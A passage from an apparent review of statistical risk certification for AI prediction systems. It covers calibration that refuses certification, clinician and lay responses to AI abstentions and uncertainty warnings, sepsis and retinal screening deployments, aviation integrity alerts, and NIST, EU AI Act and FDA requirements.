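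The drop from 583 to 8 comes from the practical version having to estimate the change in the mix, and from smaller differences in how the two versions divide up δ and test the answer rate. A weak model can't explain the drop, because the populations were identical for both versions. In one combination, the version with full knowledge certified every run when given 16,384 cases, while the practical version needed 1,048,576.

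Liu and colleagues then applied the practical version to real data. Two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions about passages. The calibration questions came from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, and the new questions came from NewsQA, which uses news stories. The method had to keep error to at most 10% while answering at least 60% of questions, with δ = 5%. It refused in all 1,000 resamples of the data for each model. It also refused under 11 variants of its settings for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

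The 2,000 refusals come from resampling, so they cover only two models on one pair of datasets. They are also weak evidence about the models, because the method refused in nearly all of the simulated combinations. The separate estimate of the feasibility frontier is stronger evidence, at 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even with a 20% target, DeepSeek could answer only about 53% of questions (the 95% interval ends just below 60%). The refusals were therefore probably correct, although the method would likely have refused a somewhat better model too.

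Without a certificate, an operator following the rule that relied on estimates alone would have wrongly claimed success for Llama in 99.9% of resamples, when the true error rate was about 28%. For DeepSeek, the operator would have made this mistake once in 1,000 resamples.

### Cases on which experts disagree

A certificate can also hide errors on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. Surgeons removing a gallbladder through small incisions are supposed to clear the surrounding tissue until they can identify the structures they are about to clip, which is called the "critical view of safety". *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) tested software that watches the video of the operation and confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. A false confirmation could contribute to a bile duct injury.

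Three experts rated each video. Xiang and colleagues call a video disputed if two experts found the view insufficient and one found it sufficient. Of the 495 insufficient videos in their development data, 135 were disputed. The standard calibration rule lets the software falsely confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. Their certified rule guarantees the 10% limit with high probability and applies it separately to all insufficient videos, to disputed ones, and to groups by equipment vendor and country. It also limits confirmations that come before the view is visible.

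The study used 700 videos to develop both rules, fixed the code and thresholds, and then ran a single test on 300 videos from 18 countries. The standard rule falsely confirmed 8 of 39 disputed videos (21%), about twice its nominal limit, and the certified rule 2 of 39 (5%). But the certified rule confirmed only 10% of the sufficient videos on time, compared with 35% for the standard rule.

The test includes too few disputed videos to establish by itself that the certified rule met its limit, since the 95% upper bound on the rule's false-confirmation rate is 15%. The guarantee depends on the 135 disputed videos in the development data. The certified rule has both a stronger type of guarantee and separate limits for groups, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. During calibration, the limit on disputed videos determined the threshold, so that limit probably accounts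 for much of the improvement.

A more accurate recogniser might not solve the problem. A video that convinced one expert in three usually looks more like a sufficient video than a video that convinced nobody, so software that tracks expert opinion will give it a higher score. Assuming that each panel is a random draw from a larger pool of experts, Xiang and colleagues prove that the rule with the most correct confirmations at a given average false-confirmation rate also falsely confirms the most disputed videos. Across 11 scoring methods in their development data, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos. The rank correlation was 0.89, but its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.92.

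The certified rule needs expert ratings only for calibration, so nobody has to determine during an operation whether a video is disputed. At δ = 10%, calibrating for a 10% limit requires at least 22 disputed videos. Endoscapes2023, another public dataset of the same operation, has only 20 in its development data, so calibration there would end in refusal however good the software was.

The 10% limit applies to the share of insufficient videos that the software confirms. A surgeon who sees a confirmation needs to know the selective risk, which is the share of confirmations that are wrong, and the limit does not control it. On the test videos, about half of the certified rule's confirmations were of insufficient views. Xiang and colleagues do not claim the software is clinically useful in its present form.

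### Why these rates do not describe deployed systems

The studies count failures differently. When calibration and test data came from the same source, Zhou and Wang report 4 overruns in 6,600 runs of certified rules, including all runs in which the rule answered nothing and so could not overrun. Kotte reports one overrun in 409, counting only certificates that the procedure issued, which is closer to what a user of a certified system would want to know. Both studies record an overrun when the error rate on a finite test set exceeds the target, which can happen even if the true risk is within the target. The test can also miss a true risk that is above the target.

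Repeatedly splitting the data, as in Kotte's experiments and those of Zhou and Wang, shows how much the result depends on which cases are used for calibration. Ding and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues used a single test, which can't show this, but Xiang and colleagues fixed everything in advance, which prevents researchers from tuning a method until it passes. Researchers can know the true risk only in a simulation, where the populations are invented.

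None of these designs samples from the systems that organisations use. When Kotte redrew the calibration and test data 200 times, the betting bound usually certified between 79 and 86 of the 716 settings. When Kotte resampled the settings themselves, the number ranged from 64 to 96. Neither range accounts for Kotte's choice of models, datasets, scores and targets, which largely determines the refusal rate. The rate would have been lower with more JSON tasks and higher with more trivia questions.

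Operators may well see fewer refusals than these benchmarks suggest, because they can choose tasks their model does well, use a stronger model than the ones tested here and set a target they expect to meet. They may also see more overruns, because their cases change after calibration in ways that a random split does not reproduce. To estimate these rates, researchers would need a record of operators' calibration attempts, including failed ones, and correct labels for a sample of cases after deployment.

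## How people respond to abstentions and uncertainty warnings

If the triage classifier gives no label, the hospital expects the nurse to assess the patient just as well as nurses did before the classifier existed. If the hospital shows an uncertified label with a warning, it expects the nurse to rely on the label less. Researchers have tested both expectations in experiments, though mostly with warnings about single cases rather than about a whole system.

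### What clinicians missed when the tool abstained

The study closest to the triage example is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. In an online survey, 259 hospital clinicians, about three quarters of them physicians, diagnosed and treated patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

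Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI and the other six with a model's scores for each disease. Three of those six cases included at least one disease on which the model was badly wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw a version that withheld the bad scores and displayed a message saying the tool was deferring to them.

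A real selective system sometimes withholds correct predictions or shows incorrect ones. To keep such mistakes out of the experiment, Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135. The model's average accuracy was 10% on those 28 and 91% on the other 107. The table shows how clinicians did on the 28.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
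|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the incorrect predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant increase. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant.

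Abstention didn't reduce the benefit of the good predictions, which both groups saw. On those, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with abstentions.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of any difference from that baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, whose rates of missed treatment were almost the same. The survey took only about 20 minutes and put no patient at risk, so clinicians may have been less careful than they would be on a ward.

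### Does silence reassure?

A clinician might take a missing score as a sign that the tool had found nothing. To prevent this, Jabbour and colleagues required everyone in the abstention group to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before continuing. The correct answer was that the tool was giving no input and that its prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. Missed treatments still rose despite this check.

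Clinicians may have taken the system's abstentions as weak evidence against the disease. Their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed, but they made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real cases. The treatment results fit this explanation less well, because missed treatments rose without a matching fall in unneeded ones.

Another explanation is that the tool still displayed its scores for the other diseases. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may settle on heart failure because that diagnosis is on the screen. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), which simple reassurance would not explain. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

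Experience with decision support may limit the rise in missed treatments when a tool abstains. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians.

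In the triage hospital, a nurse who is used to seeing "urgent" on the sickest patients' files might take a blank file as good news. That risk comes from abstaining on only some patients. If the hospital withholds every label after a refusal, a missing label carries no information about the patient. The extra missed treatments are therefore a reason for caution about case-by-case abstention, but a weak argument against switching a system off.

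### Showing the prediction anyway

The hospital could also show the label and say that the classifier would normally have abstained. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared this with showing the notice alone. They recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's guess was right for half of them. Each photograph came with no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both the notice and the guess.

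Participants were right 61.9% of the time with the notice alone and 58.4% with no message. The published averages imply about 59% with both the notice and the guess, and between 56% and 57% with the guess alone. These differences are small for a task where chance accuracy is 50%, but the benefit of the notice and the harm from the guess were both statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people inferred from the notice that the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder.

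The harm came from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. When the model's guess was wrong and appeared without a notice, participants were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 percentage points worse than with no message. When the guess was right, their accuracy improved by 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, so a correct guess could change fewer answers. They also followed the guess more when they were unsure of their own answer. When a wrong guess came with the notice, accuracy was around 50%, so the notice seems to have offset much of the anchoring.

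The average effect in this experiment depends heavily on the fact that half of the guesses were wrong. If the gain of 5.1 points and the loss of 8.7 points held for any mix of photographs, showing the guess would improve accuracy whenever the model was right on more than about 63% of them. In the clinician study, showing good predictions raised treatment accuracy by 5 points and showing bad ones lowered it by 12, so showing every prediction would beat using no AI if roughly 70% or more were good. Both calculations are crude, since people would probably follow a better model more closely.

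In the invented hospital's sample notice, physicians found 12 of 400 labels wrong, so 97% were right even though the system had failed certification. Experiments in which at least half of the displayed predictions are wrong therefore overstate the average harm of showing labels like these. For the few patients with a wrong label, though, the anchoring could be just as strong.

The notice itself helped the people looking at photographs in one study but did not help the clinicians in the other. Jabbour and colleagues attribute this difference to the task, because the photographs required a single yes-or-no answer, while the clinicians had to reason about three diseases with scores for only some of them. The outcome measure may also contribute, because overall accuracy can stay level or improve while people miss more of what they are looking for. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific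 results would hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

### When a language model says it isn't sure

A language model can put the warning in its answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with an expression of uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

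| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no expression of uncertainty | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with the AI that never expressed uncertainty. The general wording had weaker effects, none of them significant in this comparison. People who saw the first-person wording were also less willing to use the system.

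The warning reduced over-reliance without removing it. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw the AI's confident answers. In the first-person group, people were right on 52.0% of these questions when the wrong answer came with a warning and on 43.6% when it did not. The people without AI did best overall and finished faster. This isn't surprising with an AI that is wrong half the time, and we can't infer much from it about how people would do with a more accurate one.

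The warnings may also have made people more careful about answers that carried no warning. People in the first-person group answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the AI expressed uncertainty and 73.6% when it didn't, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw a warning. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from people being warier of the system in general.

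The way an answer expresses confidence strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". The listed rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each rests on only about 25 responses. They also can't be compared directly with the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured, because people often reach the same answer as an AI without relying on it. In that study, the group that saw no AI agreed with it 58.4% of the time.

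### Lists of labels with a stated guarantee

A prediction set expresses uncertainty through its length. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of whether this helps people. The 450 participants identified objects in photographs shown for less than a quarter of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of name in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the true label about equally often, and they told participants how often that was.

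People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with no help on all three tasks, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. They also did better than people with fixed lists of three, by 0.4 to 0.7. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. The lists did not consistently save time.

The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with longer lists, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. A system that lists every label after a failed calibration never produces a single-label list, so it would offer little of this benefit.

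This trial also comes closest to testing a stated guarantee. Participants read that the lists contained the true label 94%, 92% or 98% of the time, depending on the task, and they chose an answer from the list 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, respectively. They seem to have trusted the lists about as much as the guarantee justified, but the trial can't show that the guarantee caused this, because no group saw the lists without it. Participants could have learned how reliable the lists were from experience, since they practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every trial. A triage nurse may not get such feedback until hours later, if at all.

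*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of such a list, or prediction set, is not well defined, and that its effect compared with other ways of showing uncertainty is still poorly understood. A doctor given a list of two diagnoses with a 95% guarantee can't tell from it which is more likely. Cresswell and colleagues did not compare their lists with a single label and a confidence score. On two of their three tasks, the model's top label alone was more accurate than people who had the lists.

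### Warning fatigue

People may stop reading a warning they see too often. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue this about software agents that act on a user's behalf. An agent that must be very sure of the user's intentions before acting alone will keep asking for confirmation, and the user will learn to approve requests without reading them. Bhatia and Neuman cite earlier research on computer security warnings in support but present no measurements of their own, and nobody knows how well that research applies to warnings about predictions.

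To measure fatigue, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same warning early and late, or randomly vary how often it appears. The experiments on abstention and expressed uncertainty didn't vary the frequency. Kim and colleagues attached a warning to four of eight answers and acknowledge that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. Participants in the wildlife study saw the deferral notice on about 40 photographs, and it still helped on average. But the notice could have helped a lot at the start and not at all by the end, and the session lasted half an hour at most.

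Abstention might also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment to measure this. One group receives advice on every decision, while for the other the AI abstains on some of the first six. The researchers then compare how often the two groups accept advice on two further decisions. The session takes about 15 minutes, so it can detect a quick change in trust but not the slow loss of attention that Bhatia and Neuman predict.

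### A warning about the whole system

None of these studies tested a notice that a system's risk could not be certified at its target level. The warnings they tested mostly concerned single cases and appeared on only some of them, so people could at least use them to judge which cases needed more care. A notice about a failed certification is the same for every patient, so a nurse can't use it to decide which labels to check.

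The warnings in Kim and colleagues' experiment also did not track errors, because the researchers attached them at random to right and wrong answers. In the first-person group, a warning raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Given those effects, such a warning improves average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For labels that are 97% right, it would lower accuracy by about 2.7 points, because people would overrule more correct labels than wrong ones. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so they show a possible problem with blanket warnings but do not reliably estimate its size. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, although overlooking an urgent patient is worse than seeing someone too early.

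A general notice might still make staff more careful, as the warnings seem to have done in that experiment. It might also stop having an effect after the first week, and a constant notice seems more likely to lose its effect than an occasional warning. Staff could also misread its purpose. Of the 186 people who saw expressions of uncertainty, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, which is roughly what the warning meant, but a few thought its purpose was to avoid liability. "Not certified" may sound more like a legal disclaimer than "I'm not sure" does.

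A direct test would randomly assign nurses to work with no labels, with labels alone, or with labels and the notice, and would count missed urgent patients separately from false alarms. It would have to run for weeks to detect fatigue. Suppose the notice raised the share of wrong labels that nurses correct from 44% to 52%, about the effect of the first-person warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 610 wrong labels in each group that sees labels. Only about 3 labels in 100 would be wrong, so each of those groups would need about 20,000 labelled patients. A laboratory study can use fewer patients by making half of the labels wrong, but its participants are then using a much worse system than the one the hospital wants to evaluate.

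## What deployed systems do and what rules require

Hospitals and clinics already use prediction systems that sometimes abstain on individual patients, such as COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, and automatic screening for diabetic eye disease. In aviation, a satellite-navigation receiver alerts the pilot when it can no longer guarantee its accuracy, even if the displayed position is probably correct. The experiments on AI users did not include this kind of warning.

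### A sepsis predictor with an "indeterminate" label

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis in emergency departments and intensive care units. Each hour it calculates a risk score from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records. It first compares the patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each set it calculates a p-value, which here is the share of stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient. If both p-values are 5% or lower, COMPOSER labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

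COMPOSER therefore abstains when a patient's data look unfamiliar, whereas the triage classifier abstains when its confidence is low. Missing laboratory results, a data-entry error or an unusual patient can each make COMPOSER abstain. A patient with ordinary data still gets a score, even if sepsis is as likely as not. The 5% setting is not a target risk, because it doesn't limit how often the scores are wrong. It doesn't determine how often the system abstains either, and COMPOSER abstained on 14% to 25% of patient-hours, depending on the group of patients. The rate was probably this high in part because the researchers had chosen stored examples with few missing values and small prediction errors.

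After training COMPOSER, the researchers tested it on about 423,000 patients at two US medical centres. COMPOSER labelled about 20% of hours indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. In the typical group, only about 1% of patients with sepsis received no score at any point in the period when COMPOSER should have given a warning.

In the second centre's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network that used the same data. In a 20-bed unit, that is just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The drop can't be attributed to abstention alone, because COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements. The reported share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same (24.3% against 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop unless COMPOSER also gave far fewer correct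 alarms.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate patients by how much data is missing, so that the system could, for example, recommend another blood test. They also suggest tracking how often the "indeterminate" label appears each week or month, and updating the algorithm when the rate rises too far. The hospital could then use the abstention rate to test whether the system still suits it.

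### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego, where it went live in December 2022. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, an alert warns of the risk of severe sepsis and lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can reply that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately. Nurses replied that they would notify a physician immediately for about 55% of alerts, and closed only 5.9% without replying. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

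Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate patients. An alert requires a high score, so a nurse would apparently see no alert whether COMPOSER had found a low risk or declined to assess the patient. In the clinician survey on respiratory failure, physicians and nurses missed more treatments when the tool withheld a prediction, even though it notified them that it had. In San Diego, the fallback is ordinary care, since nurses and physicians continue to look for sepsis in the usual way.

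In the five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than predicted. The study was not randomised, and the fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study also evaluated the whole programme, including staff training and the alert itself, so it can't show whether abstaining on unfamiliar patients saved anyone.

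COMPOSER's engineers also monitor the service as a whole. A dashboard checks whether the typical values of the inputs stay within the range seen in training, and every two weeks the team measures how many sepsis cases the system catches and how many of its alerts are right. A plan written in advance requires retraining if performance falls below a set level, which had not happened by the time of the study. The published plan does not mention telling nurses that the system has fallen below its standard.

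*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that passes uncertain patients to a second model. The system sends an alert directly if the risk score is above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for symptoms, and a calculator ranks 19 conditions that could explain them. The system alerts the nurse if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspected bacterial infection. The language model serves as a stronger fallback and ran only about ten times a day.

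In a test on 754 emergency visits, 58% of the combined system's alerts counted as correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and both caught 71% of sepsis cases. These figures may overstate the new system's accuracy, because it can send an alert when sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five, but the evaluation counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only when sepsis ranked first. Staff did not see the alerts, so the test did not measure how they would respond.

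### Eye screening and the unreadable photograph

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, screens for this damage in primary care clinics without a specialist reading the images. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. According to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, the software returns information on both image quality and the presence of disease. If the images are good enough, it reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return for screening in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

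Whether the system abstains depends on a separate algorithm that checks focus, colour, exposure and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to authorisation. When an image was poor, staff tried again. After three failed attempts, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times. The system returned a final result of "insufficient quality" only if those attempts also failed. About 24% of patients needed the drops to get a diagnosis. Because the algorithm checks the photographs rather than how certain the diagnosis is, a clear image of a borderline case still gets one of the two ordinary results.

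Of 852 patients with a complete reference diagnosis, 33 received no result because their photographs were of insufficient quality. Ten of those 33 had the disease, or 30%, compared with 24% of the patients who received a result. The 33 are too few to show that the rate is higher, but a clinic can't treat an unreadable photograph as evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease.

The number of cases the screening programme catches depends on what the clinic does with patients who get no result. Among the 819 patients with a result, the system detected 173 of 198 cases, or 87%. If the clinic sent the other 33 patients home, the programme would catch 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If it referred all 33 to an eye specialist, the programme would catch 183 of the 208, or 88%, but 23 of those appointments would be unnecessary.

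The trial is also a practical example of certifying a whole system. The company fixed the software in advance, and an outside contractor withheld the results from the company until the end. To succeed, the trial had to reject both the hypothesis that the system detects fewer than 75% of cases and the hypothesis that it correctly clears fewer than 77.5% of patients without the disease. Each test allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting its hypothesis. In the terms used for the triage classifier, the first test had a target risk of 25% missed cases and a δ of 2.5%.

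Both tests succeeded. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that the system exceeded an endpoint of 85% for detecting disease. The estimate of 87.2% exceeds 85%, but its 95% interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial certifies 75% but not 85%. The company that makes IDx-DR funded the study.

Abstention can be much more common outside such a trial. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, IDx-DR gave no result for 89 of 495 patients, or 18%. Three ophthalmologists also judged the images, and at least one could grade those of 81 of the 89 patients. However, IDx-DR never failed on a patient whose images all three could grade completely, so it seems to have abstained mostly on images that were hard for people too.

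Newer products abstain less. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye and allows the same six attempts. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports usable images for more than 99% of patients in three studies. Several of its authors work for the manufacturer. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld successor to IDx-DR that keeps essentially the same quality check.

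Some products warn users about poor images but answer anyway. The smartphone system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* prompts staff to retake a poor photograph, but it grades every image, however bad. The researchers left out patients for whom a human grader could not read the images of either eye when they calculated the system's accuracy. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't apply to those patients, although the system gives them grades that look like any others.

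### A position with a guaranteed bound

An aircraft landing in cloud may depend on satellite navigation for its height above the runway. In North America, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) supports such landings. Its ground stations know their own exact positions, so they can measure the errors in the satellite signals. The system then broadcasts corrections, together with limits on the errors that remain. From these limits and the positions of the satellites in the sky, the aircraft's receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error should almost never exceed. For height, the formula is

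$$\text{VPL} = 5.33\,\sigma_V$$

where VPL is the vertical protection level and σ_V is a deliberately cautious estimate of the standard deviation of the vertical error. If errors follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the chance that one exceeds the protection level is about one in ten million.

Each type of landing has an alert limit, the largest error allowed. For the most demanding WAAS landings, the limit is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. If σ_V is 6 metres, the protection level is 32 metres and the pilot may continue. If σ_V rises to 7 metres, the protection level is 37 metres and the receiver must withdraw the service. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards require the alert within six seconds for these landings. They allow at most two chances in ten million per approach that the error exceeds the limit without a timely alert.

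The hospital makes nearly the same comparison at calibration, with the upper confidence bound in place of the protection level and the target risk in place of the alert limit. An alert means only that the system can no longer guarantee that the error is within the limit, not that the position is wrong. WAAS heights are usually accurate to within a metre or two, so most alerts occur while the true error is far below the limit.

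Two differences make the guarantee easier to maintain in aviation. The protection level bounds the error in the current position, while the hospital's certificate covers an average over many patients. The ground stations also supply the correct answer continuously, so the system can detect a change within seconds, whereas the hospital may have to wait days for a physician to establish how urgent a patient's case was.

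After an alert, the pilot follows prewritten instructions. The receiver may switch to a simpler type of approach, with a horizontal limit of 556 metres and no vertical guidance, and the pilot must then stop descending at a greater height. Aviation authorities have in effect set a looser target in advance and changed the procedure to make it safe. If no approach is available, the pilot climbs away and uses another aid or another airport. According to the US *Aeronautical Information Manual*, the official guide for pilots, a basic GPS receiver may continue to display a position after an integrity alert, but pilots should treat it as advisory only. This position is an uncertified output with a warning, and the pilot must not use it to continue the approach.

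The alert can affect a whole region at once. The solar storms of October 2003 disturbed the upper atmosphere so much that WAAS could not keep its bound within the 50-metre vertical limit then in use. According to the US weather agency NOAA, aircraft lost the vertical service for about 15 hours on one day and 11 hours on the next. The service could be withdrawn for so long because pilots had other ways to land.

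### What the rules ask for

ICAO's standards set a numerical limit and require an alert within a set time. Member states must apply them or notify ICAO of how their own rules differ. The main rules for AI are much less specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on explainable AI in 2021 and the *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The European Union's AI Act is law. In the United States, makers of medical devices must follow FDA regulations, and FDA guidance adds recommendations.

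| Rule | Binding? | Whom the provider informs | Numerical guarantee | Abstention | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST report on explainable AI | No | The system's user | None | Yes, as a principle | No set wording |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* | No | Organisations that acquire the system, and end users | None; each organisation sets its own risk tolerance | The system should fail safely | A record of the remaining risks |
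| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The deployer, such as a hospital | None; the provider declares the accuracy | Not required; staff must be able to ignore the output or stop the system | Known circumstances that could cause harm |
| FDA regulation for retinal screening software | Yes | Health care providers, through the labelling | Measured performance with confidence intervals | Not required | Image quality and the need for follow-up care |
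| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | No | Users, including patients who operate a device themselves | None; it recommends performance figures with their uncertainty | Not required | Known limitations |

### NIST's knowledge limits

The NIST report proposes four principles for explainable AI. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed and only when it has enough confidence in its output. The report illustrates both requirements with software that identifies birds. If a user submits a photograph of an apple, the software should display a message that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a bird but is too blurred to identify the species, the software should display that explanation instead of a species name.

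COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar data matches the first half of the principle, and the triage classifier's threshold matches the second. But the report doesn't define how much confidence is enough or how an operator should show that the confidence score is meaningful. A classifier that abstains below 0.90 would follow the principle even if the hospital had failed to certify that threshold.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* comes closer to requiring evidence. It recommends that organisations show before deployment that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when used beyond its knowledge limits. It also recommends documenting the remaining risks for end users and for the organisations that acquire the system. If the hospital had set its tolerance at 5% wrong labels, 28 errors in 700 answers would not show that the system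 met it, because the upper bound on the error rate is 5.1%.

NIST's framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and NIST does not enforce the framework. A hospital could raise its tolerance to 6% after seeing the result and still follow the framework's text.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients, so the invented hospital's classifier would qualify. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has most of the duties. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

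Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must describe the accuracy the deployer can expect, known circumstances that could affect it, and foreseeable conditions that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups, such as patients over 80. The article does not require the provider to inform patients. A separate article requires deployers of listed systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but the hospital would not have to give patients an error rate.

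Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limitations, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it safely. A classifier whose labels a nurse can overrule, and which the hospital can switch off, would meet much of this requirement. The article leaves the decision to stop with people, so the software doesn't have to abstain by itself.

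Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The article sets no minimum and doesn't specify whether the declared figure should be the observed error rate or an upper bound, or how much data should support it. A company could apparently declare the classifier's observed error rate of 4% without mentioning that its test had failed to show that the true rate was at most 5%. European technical standards may eventually make these requirements more precise.

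The same article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it leaves predetermined boundaries. A satellite-navigation alert fits that description fairly well, but the introductory text is not binding, and Article 15 makes such plans optional.

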